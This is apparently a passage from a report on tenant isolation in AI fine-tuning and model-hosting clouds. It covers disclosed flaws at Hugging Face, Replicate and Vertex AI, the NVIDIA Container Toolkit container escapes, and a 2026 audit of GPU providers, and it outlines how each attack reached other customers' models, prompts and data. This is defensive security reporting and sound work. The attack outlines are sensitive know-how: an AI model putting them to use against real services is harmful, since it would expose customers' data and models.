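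Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' models. Its researchers showed that the secrets they obtained would let them move through the cluster, but they don't report opening another customer's model, so their conclusion is a reasonable inference from those secrets. The "millions of private AI models" in the report are those of AI providers in general, and the researchers did not establish how many they could have read at Hugging Face.

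The evidence is more direct for a second flaw, in Spaces, the part of Hugging Face that hosts customers' applications. Hugging Face follows a customer's build instructions to make an image, the package from which a container starts. The researchers found the running application well isolated, so they put their code in the build step instead. The build machine was connected to an internal registry, a store of images, that also served other customers. The registry required only a network connection and did not check which customer's build was connecting, so the researchers could download and overwrite every image it held. An attacker could have read other customers' applications, along with any weights packaged in them, or replaced an application with a doctored version for Hugging Face to run.

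In a post published alongside the research, Hugging Face wrote that it had resolved all the issues. It had more strictly separated the areas where models run and adopted Wiz's software for finding vulnerabilities and unsafe settings. It considered banning pickle but decided against it for the time being because so many people still used the format. Instead, it promoted a safer format, Safetensors, kept its scans and warnings, and said that it might drop pickle later. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), intruders broke into part of the company's production systems in July 2026, this time starting with a malicious dataset.

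### Replicate: one queue for every customer

Replicate runs models for customers, who can also fine-tune them and keep them private. (Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, announced in November 2025 that Replicate was joining it.) To upload a model, a customer packages it with Replicate's tool Cog, which produces a container holding the model, the software it needs and a small web server. Running customers' programs was part of the service, so the Wiz researchers could put their code in the container.

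Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, from May 2024, shows that Replicate had already blocked two obvious ways out of the container. The container had too few privileges to take over its host machine easily, and it had no Kubernetes account for reaching the control plane. But it shared a network with another container that Replicate ran beside it. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and containers in the same pod share a network. Wiz notes that developers often don't realize this.

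The neighboring container had an open, unencrypted connection to a database, and the customer's container had enough network privileges to read that traffic and add to it. The database required a password, which the researchers couldn't find, but the neighbor had already logged in, so they could insert their own commands into its connection. The database was the queue for customers' requests and results, so a container with almost no credentials of its own could reach every customer's requests through the neighbor's connection.

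Each entry in the queue contained the prompt, the name of the model, some information about the customer and an address to notify when the result was ready. The researchers tested the flaw on a second account of their own to avoid touching a real customer's data. They took that account's request out of the queue, changed the notification address to a server they controlled, and put the request back. The server received the prompt and then the output, and the researchers showed they could also alter the output.

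Many customers shared the queue, so an attacker could have read the prompts and results of all of Replicate's customers and sent questions to their private models. The researchers did not show that anyone could copy the weights, but a competitor with access to a private model can still use its answers to train an imitation.

Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. Replicate's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning) describes a full fix within 24 hours, in which the company encrypted all its internal traffic and removed the network privileges from customers' containers. The Hacker News (2024) reported that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

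The fix closed the route to the queue, but customers still shared the queue. Ben-Sasson and Riancho, two researchers at Wiz, later described reaching it again through a container escape in NVIDIA's GPU software, which exposed the queue's password on the host machine. With a separate queue and password for each customer, the second attack would have exposed only the customers whose jobs were on that machine.

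### Vertex AI: one team's job and another team's models

Vertex AI is Google Cloud's service for training and running models. It became part of a larger product in April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Google's customers divide their resources into projects, each with its own data, models and access rules. When a customer trains or deploys a model in one of these projects, Vertex AI runs the work in projects that Google owns and dedicates to that customer project alone.

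Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, describes two flaws in this arrangement. The first concerned custom jobs, which run the customer's own training program. A custom job acts under the Custom Code Service Agent, a service identity that Google creates for the project, instead of the account of the person who started it. This identity could read, change and delete the contents of all the project's storage buckets and read all its tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. An employee who had permission only to start custom jobs could therefore write one that copied every dataset in the project, including those of other teams. Such broad access is presumably convenient because a job can find its data wherever the customer has put it.

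The second flaw let one deployed model copy others. Each model in Vertex AI has a record of the container image that should run it. The researchers exported a harmless model, changed the image, imported the model again and deployed it. Their code then ran under another Google-managed identity, which had read-only access. This identity could see the project's other deployments and download their images. It could also open the storage buckets where Vertex AI had put a copy of each deployed model, and there the researchers found the adapters of fine-tuned language models. The export button in Vertex AI's web console was disabled for these adapters, even for the models' owners.

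All the customer models that the researchers copied belonged to the project they were testing. Unit 42 describes some as the work of "other teams" there and does not report access to any other Google customer's models, so the failure was between teams within one company. The researchers also got outside the customer's project by downloading some of Google's internal container images, but they couldn't determine how much those exposed.

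An outsider could have exploited the second flaw with unwitting help from an employee. In Unit 42's hypothetical scenario, an attacker posts a poisoned model on a public site, someone deploys it, and the model sends out every other model in the project. The distinction between teams and companies also no longer holds if a startup fine-tunes models for many clients in one Google project, as with a consultancy that keeps several clients in one Tinker project.

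Google fixed both flaws (SC Media, *Google fixes 2 Vertex AI flaws that could lead to privilege escalation*), but default identities with broad permissions remained. Shparaga and Hasson found in *Double Agent* (January 2026) that one such identity, the Custom Code Service Agent, was attached to Vertex AI clusters that run Ray, a library that spreads computation over many machines. A user with the read-only role "Vertex AI Viewer" could get full control of a cluster's main machine, obtain the agent's credentials and use them to read and write data in the project's storage and in BigQuery. Google told the researchers that the service was "working as intended", but passed their report to its product team.

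Unit 42's *Double Agents*, also from 2026, reports a similar problem with AI agents hosted on Vertex AI. The metadata service supplied credentials that could read all the storage in the customer's project. Google responded by documenting more clearly which identities Vertex AI uses and advising customers to provide one with fewer permissions. This response is reasonable if Google treats the project as the security boundary and means everyone who can run code inside it to be trusted with its data. That reasoning is less convincing for a role called "Viewer", which few administrators would expect to allow overwriting files.

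### Vertex AI in 2026: an upload into a stranger's storage

Another flaw in Vertex AI did let an attacker obtain models from a different company. Customers commonly upload models with a Python library from Google, which first puts the files in a temporary storage bucket. If the customer didn't specify a bucket, the library built a name from the project's identifier and the region. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, so an attacker who worked out the name could create the bucket first in their own project. The library checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it uploaded the victim's model to the attacker's bucket.

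The attacker could then replace the model before Vertex AI collected it. In Unit 42's test, Vertex AI collected the model about 2.5 seconds after the upload, and an automatic program had swapped the file within 1.5 seconds. The replacement was a pickle file that ran the attacker's code once the victim deployed what appeared to be their own model. The code sent out the credentials of the identity that runs deployed models. That identity could still read the weights of other deployments in the same Google-owned project, much as it could in 2024. The attacker thus got from one company's account to another company's models.

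The attack worked only if the attacker knew the victim's project identifier, which is often public, and the default bucket for that region did not exist yet. Unit 42 confirmed the flaw in two versions of the library, 1.139.0 and 1.140.0. Google added random characters to the bucket name on March 31, 2026, and a check of the bucket's owner on April 15. Customers have to install the update themselves because the faulty code was in a library on their own machines. The Hacker News (2026) notes that in February Google had patched a related flaw in Vertex AI's experiment-tracking feature that also let an attacker run code across the boundary between customers.

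### What a weights-only format can stop

Safetensors, the format that Hugging Face promotes, stores the names and shapes of a model's tensors (its blocks of numbers), followed by the numbers themselves. It has no instruction for calling a function, so loading a file only copies numbers into memory. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the format at Hugging Face's request. Safetensors would have stopped the attack that used the altered GPT-2, but few of the others.

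| Way in | Would a weights-only format have stopped it? | What would have limited the reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, uploaded model | Yes | Blocking the metadata service |
| Hugging Face, application build | No, the customer supplies build instructions | A registry that checks each customer's access |
| Replicate, uploaded container | No, the customer supplies a program | A separate queue for each customer |
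| Vertex AI, custom job | No, the customer supplies a program | A narrow identity for each job |
| Vertex AI, deployed model | No, the attacker changed the container image | A narrow identity for each deployment |
| Vertex AI, swapped upload | It would have stopped the code but not the swap | Checking who owns the bucket |

Old files also need converting, and a converter has to open the unsafe file first. HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024) reported that Hugging Face's bot for converting pickle models to Safetensors could itself give attackers a way in. A converter therefore needs as much isolation as a service that runs strangers' models.

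A fine-tuning provider can do better than most because it can choose the base model, accept only data and settings, and write the resulting weights itself. If it lets customers bring an adapter, it can require Safetensors and refuse any accompanying code. But the format doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the weights. In the swapped upload, an attacker could have substituted a sabotaged model in Safetensors, and only comparing it with a fingerprint taken before the upload would have revealed the swap.

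Scanning is a weaker measure, since the scanner has to distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones. Hugging Face worked with Microsoft on a scanner called Picklescan. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-checking service, announced that it was adding support for Picklescan and two other tools for model files, and it also uses language models to explain what suspicious code does. A scan protects other customers only if a bad result prevents the model from loading. Hugging Face ran flagged models anyway in 2024, so better detection wouldn't have changed the outcome. Scanning containers and training scripts is even harder, because legitimate ones also start programs and open network connections.

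### Limiting what the code can reach

A service that runs customers' code has to assume that some of it is malicious and give each job access only to its own data. In Vertex AI, a customer can replace the default identity by attaching a separate service account to each training job or deployed model. A job for one client can then read only that client's dataset, and the person who starts the job no longer gains access to the whole project through it.

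Google Cloud allows a project at most 20 such accounts per region for each service. A company with 200 clients would therefore need at least ten projects to give each one an account, and might as well give each client its own project. When customers process data in batches, Vertex AI still uses the broad default identity to reach storage and BigQuery, even if they have set up a narrower one. The largest limit is that narrow accounts are optional, so a customer who does nothing gets the default.

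Google also tells customers to rely on the default account for deployed models only for reading the deployed model's files. This guidance does not rule out broader access, and Unit 42's test in 2026 showed that the account could read more. An operator who wants to know what an identity can reach has to test it from inside a running job.

Blocking the metadata service would have confined the Hugging Face researchers to their own container. Wiz recommends using a newer version of Amazon's service with a hop limit, which makes replies expire before they reach a container on the machine. The limit doesn't help if a container uses the machine's own network directly. It is also unsuitable where jobs legitimately get their credentials from the metadata service, as they do on Vertex AI. There, the operator has to limit the credentials' permissions so that they are harmless if the customer's code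 sends them elsewhere.

Queues and registries need similar treatment because they collect many customers' material in one place. A provider can run a separate one for each customer, or share one and check every request, as with a shared parameter server. Separate ones are simpler to reason about but cost more to run, and the component that distributes work among them still has access to everything. Wiz recommends requiring authentication for registries even on internal networks. But if all build machines use the same password, a customer who takes over one of them can still open everyone's images. A build should be allowed to add its own customer's image but not to replace anybody else's.

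Poorly protected registries are common outside the large platforms too. Trend Micro's *Silent Sabotage* reports more than 8,000 registries exposed to outsiders, 70% of which allowed too much access, such as permission to upload altered images. The registries contained 1,453 AI models. These figures cover registries that Trend Micro could find from outside, so they don't show how well fine-tuning providers protect their internal ones.

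Ben-Sasson and Riancho advise providers not to rely on containers alone for isolation, and to add virtual machines or gVisor, a program that handles most of the requests a container would otherwise send to the host's kernel. Either makes the host harder to take over. But the first attack on Replicate's queue and the attack on Hugging Face's registry used network connections that the providers had left open, and code in a virtual machine with the same connections could have used them just as easily.

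## The flaw in Nvidia's container software

The attacks on Hugging Face, Replicate and Vertex AI exploited the way each company had set up its own service. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many GPU services use. A customer who could choose which container to run could use the flaw to take control of the server running it. Wiz named the flaw NVIDIAScape, and the public catalog of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-23266.

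### Why a GPU container needs the toolkit

A container can use only the files and devices that its host provides, and by default these don't include a GPU. A training program needs the GPU and NVIDIA's driver libraries, which have to match the driver on the host. Customers can't reliably pack the right libraries in advance, because they may not know which driver the server will have. The toolkit therefore adds the GPU and the libraries using a small program called a hook. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the container software runs the hook after creating the container but before starting it. The hook reads the container's configuration to find which GPUs the job should get, then makes them available inside the container.

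The hook runs on the host as root, the Linux account with unrestricted rights. It needs these rights because it gives containers access to the host's devices, and a container that could do this for itself could also take a neighbor's GPU. This is dangerous because the hook works on files supplied by the customer. In an account of an earlier flaw, Wiz noted that important restrictions on a container are not yet in force when the hook runs.

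Some operators probably run the toolkit without having chosen it. According to Wiz, it comes preinstalled in many AI platforms and virtual machine images, and NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs it automatically in Kubernetes clusters.

### How a customer's settings reached the host

Besides files, a container image can contain environment variables, which are named settings that programs look up when they start, such as the language to use or the location of a cache. Some influence which code a program loads.

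These settings are meant for the programs inside the container, but Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the type of hook NVIDIA used also inherits them unless the developer prevents it. The hook therefore started on the host, as root, with settings the customer had written. Its working directory held the container's files, so a setting could direct it to code the customer had put in the image. The hook then ran that code as root before the container started.

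The attack didn't depend on corrupting memory or on precise timing, and the instructions for building the malicious image were three lines long. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*, the Wiz researchers demonstrated it at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking competition, and won $30,000. NVIDIA's fix stops such settings from reaching the hook. Operators who couldn't update right away could switch the hook off, since it only made containers built for one version of NVIDIA's software work with another.

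### What root control exposes

Root can read every file on the server and inspect every running program. On a training server, that includes every job's cached datasets, tokenized copies, checkpoints and adapters. Encrypting the disks doesn't help while the jobs are running. If a server with eight GPUs is training one 84 MB adapter on each, an attacker could copy all eight adapters in about five seconds at 1 Gbit/s.

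The attacker can also change files. If the provider records a fingerprint of the weights on the same server when training ends, an attacker who alters an adapter just before then will get a valid fingerprint for the altered version.

An attacker with root access to the server can extend the damage beyond it by taking the storage credentials of every job there and the server's own identity, the kind of identity the researchers used at Hugging Face. When the Wiz researchers tested the earlier toolkit flaw at several cloud providers, they could in some cases take over a whole Kubernetes cluster that served multiple customers.

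The flaw is most dangerous where customers can bring their own containers. Tinker customers can't supply an image containing the attack, but an engineer at a provider like Tinker could still introduce it by accident by running a poisoned image from a public registry. Wiz therefore advises operators not to assume a server is safe just because it can't be reached from the internet.

### What the 9.0 and the 37% measure

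NVIDIA rated the flaw critical, with a score of 9.0 out of 10. The score's breakdown in the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) describes an easy attack that requires only an ordinary user's rights and no action by the victim, and that can do severe damage beyond the component where it starts. NVIDIA assumed an attacker on an adjacent network. The score would be 9.9 for an attacker anywhere on the internet, which arguably better describes a customer who uploads an image to a public service. The record also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which knew of no exploitation on July 18, 2025. Wiz had published the details only one day earlier, so the assessment is weak evidence about what happened later.

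Wiz also estimated that 37% of cloud environments were vulnerable. The Hacker News reported this as the share that the flaw "affects". SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* more carefully describes a prediction, based on more than 100,000 public cloud environments, that about 37% "could be vulnerable". For the earlier flaw, Wiz had published a figure of about 33%, which TechNadu's *Nvidia Container Vulnerability Allowing Complete Host Takeover Affects 35% of Cloud Environments* explains as the share running a vulnerable version of the toolkit.

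The 37% presumably counts the same thing. If so, a company with one outdated GPU machine that runs only its own containers counts as much as a provider with thousands of customers. The number measures how widely organizations had installed the software. It reveals little about how many fine-tuning services would have let one customer reach another, which depends on who can run containers there and what else runs on the same machine. (Wiz sells software that finds vulnerable machines, so it also has a commercial interest in large numbers.)

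### A component that keeps failing

Wiz had reported the earlier flaw, CVE-2024-0132, to NVIDIA on September 1, 2024. The toolkit checked which library files a container's image held and then, in a separate step, mounted them where the container's programs would look for them. A crafted image could change what a file name referred to between the two steps, making the toolkit mount the host's entire file system inside the container. At first the attacker could only read these files. But they included a connection to the service that starts containers on the host, which the attacker could use to start an unrestricted container and take over the machine.

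NVIDIA released a fix on September 26, but its security team noticed that the fix was incomplete, and Wiz held back the technical details until a second one was ready. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* and Yupeng's (2025) *CVE-2025-23359*, a Huawei researcher's notice titled with the second flaw's number, both report finding the remaining hole while reviewing the patch. Operators who had updated promptly in September were still vulnerable into early 2025. According to Trend Micro, even the second fix protects a machine only if its operator leaves a certain optional feature off.

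| Flaw | Published | Score | Toolkit versions affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359, a way around that fix | February 2025 | 8.3 | up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266, NVIDIAScape | July 2025 | 9.0 | up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2025-23267 | July 2025 | 8.5 | up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

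The July 2025 details come from NVIDIA's bulletin, which the French security team CERT-Renater reposted as *Security Bulletin* (2025). The bulletin also lists the GPU Operator as affected up to version 25.3.0 and fixed in 25.3.1. Wiz's post lists 25.3.1 as vulnerable too, apparently by mistake. Researchers at Huawei Cloud found that month's second flaw, in which another hook could follow a misleading link in a crafted image. It could allow tampering and outages but not theft. The 2026 flaw, described in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, again involves a gap between the time the software checks something and the time it uses it.

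At least four of the five flaws arise while the toolkit prepares a container from an image that an attacker has designed. Using the Container Device Interface, a newer way of describing devices to containers, protected machines from the 2024 flaw but could expose them to NVIDIAScape, which in toolkit versions before 1.17.5 affected only machines that used the interface. The latest fix probably won't be the last, so operators have to plan for someone escaping from a container.

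### The retest in 2026

On July 17, 2025, the day Wiz published its findings, Amazon issued a critical advisory, *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (AWS, 2025), to users of its version of Linux. Other companies took much longer. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, tried the attack again between April and July 2026, during an audit of 25 companies that rent out GPUs. The testers built an image with harmless code that records whether the hook has run it and with what rights. At multiple providers, the hook ran the code as root, nine months to a year after NVIDIA had published the fix.

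In these cases the "host" was itself a virtual machine, and the testers did not try to break out of it. Nanos and colleagues conclude that platforms relying only on containers are much less secure than those that run every container inside a virtual machine.

The retest is good evidence for Wiz's view that containers should not be the only barrier. These providers had failed to install a well-publicized fix for a critical flaw, and the second barrier, the virtual machine, limited the consequences. The retest is weaker evidence that virtual machines are hard to break, since nobody attacked them in it. Elsewhere in the audit, the testers broke out of virtual machines on shared servers. The benefit also depends on who shares the virtual machine. If a provider runs ten customers' containers in one virtual machine, an attacker who gains root control of it can reach all ten.

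Two events in late 2026 show that attackers can get past virtual machines as well. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a flaw that let researchers read the host's memory from live sandboxes at Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. They ran code on a host only in the laboratory. The other event was an attack on NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center. On December 6, the company disclosed that intruders had used flaws in an NVIDIA GPU driver to break into containers. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) reports that malicious code was later found on some hypervisors and that some customers' virtual servers had communicated with outside addresses. NHN Cloud has not identified the flaws or confirmed any theft of personal data. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened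 the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) notes that the company also disabled part of a compromised management tool. The intruders may therefore have reached the hypervisors through that tool rather than by breaking out of a virtual machine.

A second barrier helps because an attacker needs a flaw in both at the same time. Suppose a provider's containers have an exploitable flaw on 30 days of the year and its virtual machines on 10. If those days fell at random, both would be exploitable together for less than one day a year on average. The overlap is probably larger, since a provider that is slow to update one layer is likely to be slow with the other. Nanos and colleagues therefore also consider it bad design to rely on virtual machines alone to separate customers, though less serious than relying on containers alone.

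### What stronger barriers stop and cost

If each customer has a separate virtual machine and the toolkit runs inside it, an attack on the toolkit can't reach other customers. The same protection covers attacks on the GPU driver if the provider assigns a whole GPU to the virtual machine and installs the driver there. An attacker could still reach other customers through the hypervisor or through any networks, storage or credentials they share.

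This arrangement uses some memory for each extra kernel and gives the provider another layer of software to keep up to date. The larger drawback is usually lost flexibility. When a GPU assigned to one customer's virtual machine is idle, the provider can't easily use it for another customer's job, and customers in separate virtual machines can't train on one copy of the base model. Services like Tinker would lose the most from this arrangement and have the least need for it.

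A sandboxed container runtime such as gVisor, which shields the host's kernel, is a cheaper compromise because the provider can still put many customers on one server without giving each a virtual machine. It slows requests to the kernel, which matters more for a job that constantly reads small files than for one that mostly computes on the GPU. However, gVisor also relies on NVIDIA's toolkit to set up GPU containers, and that step happens outside the sandbox. Wiz confirmed that the 2024 flaw could place the host's files inside a gVisor container, although the final step to full control needed adjusting on some versions of Linux. The sandbox also passes GPU requests to the host's driver, so a job may still be able to exploit flaws in the driver. gVisor is therefore a much weaker barrier against the kind of flaw described here than against ordinary attacks on the kernel.

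Giving each customer a whole server leaves no other customers on the machine to attack, but it wastes more money the less of the server the customer can use. A customer who needs only one of a server's eight GPUs leaves seven idle, worth $210,000 to $280,000 at the prices Sheinberg and colleagues cite. Large AI labs hardly face this problem because they can fill whole clusters. Nanos and colleagues report that these labs use physical servers without the provider's virtual machines and generally give the provider read-only access to their systems.

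When a provider resets a physical server for the next customer, it has to reset the network card too. Many GPU servers have a network card called a BlueField, a small computer with its own processor, memory and copy of Linux. Providers use it to keep customers' networks separate. By default, the card accepts commands from whoever administers the server, on the assumption that this person works for the provider. But when a provider rents out a whole server, the administrator is often the customer, who could tamper with the network rules or install altered software on the card. Those changes would remain after the provider wiped the server's disks and reinstalled its operating system.

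The SemiAnalysis testers checked only a handful of providers and found the connection to the card open on at least one server. NVIDIA offers a "zero-trust" mode that closes it. Nanos and colleagues recommend restricting the server's access to the card and, to be safe, also reinstalling the card's software and firmware each time a server changes hands. Reinstalling them adds work to every handover, and a provider that rents servers by the hour has to automate it.

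## An audit of 25 GPU clouds in 2026

The retest of NVIDIA's container software was part of a wider audit. SemiAnalysis rates companies that rent out GPUs. Its grades run from Platinum down to Underperforming, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*. From April to July 2026, while preparing a new edition of the ratings, SemiAnalysis examined 32 clusters at 25 of these companies. It published its security findings on August 30.

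The findings matter for fine-tuning because a fine-tuning company may rent GPUs from such a cloud. The cloud then treats the company as a single tenant, and all its customers' jobs run under one account. If the cloud fails to keep tenants apart, many of those customers could be exposed at once, however careful the company is.

### How the testers worked

The testers had the same access as an ordinary customer. On each cluster, they compared the installed software with a list of the oldest safe versions and checked how the provider had set up the network, storage and monitoring. They also interviewed providers and their customers about parts of the design that the testers couldn't see from a customer account.

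Nanos and colleagues stress that they discovered no new flaws. They looked for flaws and mistakes that others had already described publicly, some more than three years earlier. They wrote most of their demonstration code by hand or with open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4, because the leading commercial models refused to help. The audit probably understates what a determined attacker could do, since an attacker could use the same descriptions and models and might also know some unpublished flaws.

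The testers reported their findings to the providers and gave them 90 days to respond. No deadline expired, and in every case the provider confirmed a fix in writing or the testers verified it themselves. When a provider was slow or confrontational, the testers told its current and prospective customers and its investors.

The audit shows that these failures happen in commercial services, but not how often. Nanos and colleagues name Microsoft's Azure for an outdated GPU driver, but they don't name the providers behind the four main findings. They also don't report how many of the 25 providers failed each test, and the four findings rest on only five described cases. SemiAnalysis sells research and benefits from attention to its ratings, so it has a reason to publish the most striking examples. Hedgehog, which makes network software, claims in its post *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper.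 It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't* that somebody always made a mistake across the 32 clusters, which the audit doesn't show.

### A dashboard key that could read everyone's logs

One provider collected measurements from its machines in Prometheus, a database for such data, and displayed them to customers in Grafana, a charting program. At first the testers' dashboard showed their own four servers and, by mistake, another customer's machine. After they reported this, each customer's dashboard showed only that customer's data. The testers then found that the key their dashboard used to query the database could read every customer's logs and metrics, so the provider was separating customers' data only in what the dashboards displayed.

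Anyone with the key could bypass the dashboard and query the database. The testers did this and received data about banks, telecom companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where they were testing.

The data they list includes how busy each GPU was, how much traffic passed between GPUs, project and container names, and the size of each directory, but no training examples or weights. A competitor could still learn a good deal about a fine-tuning job. A project name may identify a client or a product, and GPU activity shows when a job started, how long it ran and how many GPUs it used. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine ordinary GPU readings to tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. GPU readings may also reveal a model's design. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification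 Challenge* (2022) set the task of telling ten neural network designs apart using more than 17,000 labeled GPU recordings.

Directory sizes hint at the training method. For a base model with 8 billion weights, a directory that grows by 84 MB at regular intervals suggests a rank-16 adapter, while increases of around 100 GB suggest full fine-tuning with a saved optimizer state. If the program saves once per epoch, the number of increases equals the number of passes through the dataset.

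The text of log messages would be more damaging, since error messages can contain parts of a customer's data. Nanos and colleagues write that the key gave access to logs as well as metrics, but they don't describe any such messages. An attacker could also use the data to find other targets, because it showed that some customers' servers had an administration program exposed, possibly in a version with a known flaw. The testers didn't try to exploit that flaw because they had no such server of their own.

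To fix this, the provider has to give each customer a separate key and make the database, or a service in front of it, check the key on every query. Nanos and colleagues also advise against using the same monitoring system for the provider's internal logs and the logs it shows customers.

### Partition keys on the training network

A GPU cluster usually has a frontend network, which connects it to the internet, and a backend network, which connects its servers to one another. A training job that spans several servers exchanges gradients over the backend, using remote direct memory access (RDMA). As Oracle explains, RDMA lets one machine move data directly into another's main memory or GPU memory. The transfer is fast because the receiving machine's processor has little to do, but it also skips the checks that software would normally make.

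InfiniBand, a type of backend network that NVIDIA sells, separates customers with partition keys. A program called the subnet manager assigns each server one or more keys, and servers can't choose their own partitions. Every ordinary packet carries a key. If it doesn't match one that the receiver holds, the receiver's network card or the switch next to it discards the packet.

According to NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, a partition key has 16 bits. Fifteen give the partition's number, and the other marks the holder as a full or limited member. Two machines can communicate if their partition numbers match and at least one is a full member. Every network also has a default partition, through which the subnet manager reaches the servers. The default partition's key in hexadecimal is FFFF for a full member and 7FFF for a limited one. In the table, A601 and B002 are full members' keys for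 two customers' private partitions.

| Sender's key | Receiver's key | Does the packet arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| A601 | A601 | Yes, both are full members of one partition |
| A601 | B002 | No, the partitions differ |
| FFFF | FFFF | Yes, both are full members of the default partition |
| FFFF | 7FFF | Yes, one is a full member |
| 7FFF | 7FFF | No, both are limited members |

A server can hold several keys at once. If two customers' servers each have a private key but are also full members of the default partition, they can still communicate through it, so the private partitions don't isolate them.

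One provider had made this mistake. It had given the testers' cluster the private key A601 but left FFFF active. When the testers ran a standard query, they received 532 names of machines and endpoints, some of which revealed who the other customers were. They stopped there and told the provider to delete the default key and change the separate key that protects the network's directory.

At another provider, the testers' servers belonged to a private partition but were also full members of the default one. The testers could find 80 machines on the network but couldn't get test messages through between their own four servers. The provider said it had rushed to hand over the machines and had not finished setting them up for production. A test cluster prepared in a rush may be worse than what paying customers get, but this one shared a network with machines that weren't the testers'.

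At least one of these tests dates from November 2025, before the main audit. SemiAnalysis had already published that result, and in April 2026 the provider's marketing team asked it twice to remove or rephrase the sentence about visible endpoints. The team said engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the date of the test.

Seeing a machine's name does not let an attacker read its memory, which RDMA protects with memory keys. According to *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025), anyone with a valid memory key and the right address can read or write the memory without a further login, so a leaked key could let one tenant read or corrupt another's data. On InfiniBand, the network card also checks that the memory key belongs to the connection on which it arrives. The testers did not try to get past this check, but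 a correct partition would have blocked an attacker earlier, before they could open a connection.

The partitions themselves also need protection. The packets that configure the network are exempt from partition checks, so a separate management key is needed to stop customers from sending their own. The provider with the 80 visible machines had no such key. A customer with full control of a server could therefore have tried to reconfigure the network, perhaps including the partitions. NVIDIA's network cards have a setting that stops a server from sending such packets.

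NVIDIA's security guide describes these keys as access tokens that play no part in cryptographic operations. They encrypt nothing, so the network itself does not hide gradients from someone who controls a switch. A June 2026 NVIDIA post nevertheless describes tenants on a shared InfiniBand network as "cryptographically and logically separated".

Kubernetes' network rules don't fill the gap, because they apply to ordinary internet-style traffic and have no effect on RDMA. An operator who has written careful rules may therefore have left the training network completely open. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem on Isambard-AI, a British national AI supercomputer with a different backend network, HPE's Slingshot. Without changes, all containers on a server shared access to its Slingshot devices,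 so the network couldn't distinguish their traffic. The team fixed this by tying each container's network permission to an identifier that the host assigns and that code in the container can't alter.

### From a shared server to another customer's account

The most serious finding combined several ordinary mistakes. One provider used vCluster, software that gives each customer their own Kubernetes control plane, so each appears to have a separate cluster. The provider chose the shared nodes option, which runs all customers' containers on one pool of servers. The alternative, private nodes, also gives each customer separate servers.

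The testers could first see the names of other customers' workspaces and details of the physical servers. They then found that the cluster's software was more than two years out of date and that the provider hadn't properly enforced rules to block traffic between customers. On every server, the Kubernetes agent that starts containers also had a public internet address. Together, these mistakes created three possible ways to obtain another customer's credentials and run code in that customer's account.

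The testers built one of the three attacks in an afternoon. The provider then set up a second account for them, and they ran code in it from their first account. They didn't attack a real customer, but the result is stronger evidence than a list of outdated software because it shows that an attacker could combine the provider's mistakes in a live service. The provider fixed the mistakes after several months of reminders, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

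Another customer on this cluster was a well-known company that sells access to open-weight models. Its users probably didn't know which GPU cloud it used, yet an attacker there could have read their prompts. The attacker might also have altered the answers, which is especially dangerous when a coding agent runs the commands they contain. A fine-tuning company in the same position would have exposed its customers' datasets and adapters.

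vCluster's developer replied in September. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) states that the provider had ignored the documentation, which recommends private nodes for customers who don't trust each other. Shared nodes, the company explains, are meant for teams within one organization. A separate control plane lets each team choose its own settings and Kubernetes version, but it doesn't stop someone who escapes from a container from reaching a neighbor on the same server.

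The reply is fair as a description of the software, but it leaves out a problem of timing. Private nodes became generally available only in August 2025. If the provider's copy of vCluster was as old as the rest of its software, it came from 2024 or earlier and didn't offer them. The provider should still have upgraded or given each customer a separate cluster, but it may not have had the recommended option in front of it when it chose shared nodes. (SemiAnalysis endorses private nodes by name in its rating criteria, so it was criticizing the misuse of a product it otherwise recommends.)

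### Wiping a machine before the next customer

The provider with the vCluster installation also moved servers from one customer to another without setting them up again. Reinstalling a server doesn't remove any changes the last customer made to the software on a BlueField network card, because that software is stored on the card itself. The card, which NVIDIA calls a data processing unit (DPU), takes work such as routing, firewalls and storage access off the server's main processor. In the card's default mode, according to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, its software controls all the server's network traffic.

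In NVIDIA's reference design, the card also handles connections to storage, so the next customer's dataset and checkpoints would pass through it. Altered software on the card could copy them unless the customer had encrypted them first. The testers don't report altering the software on any card they could reach.

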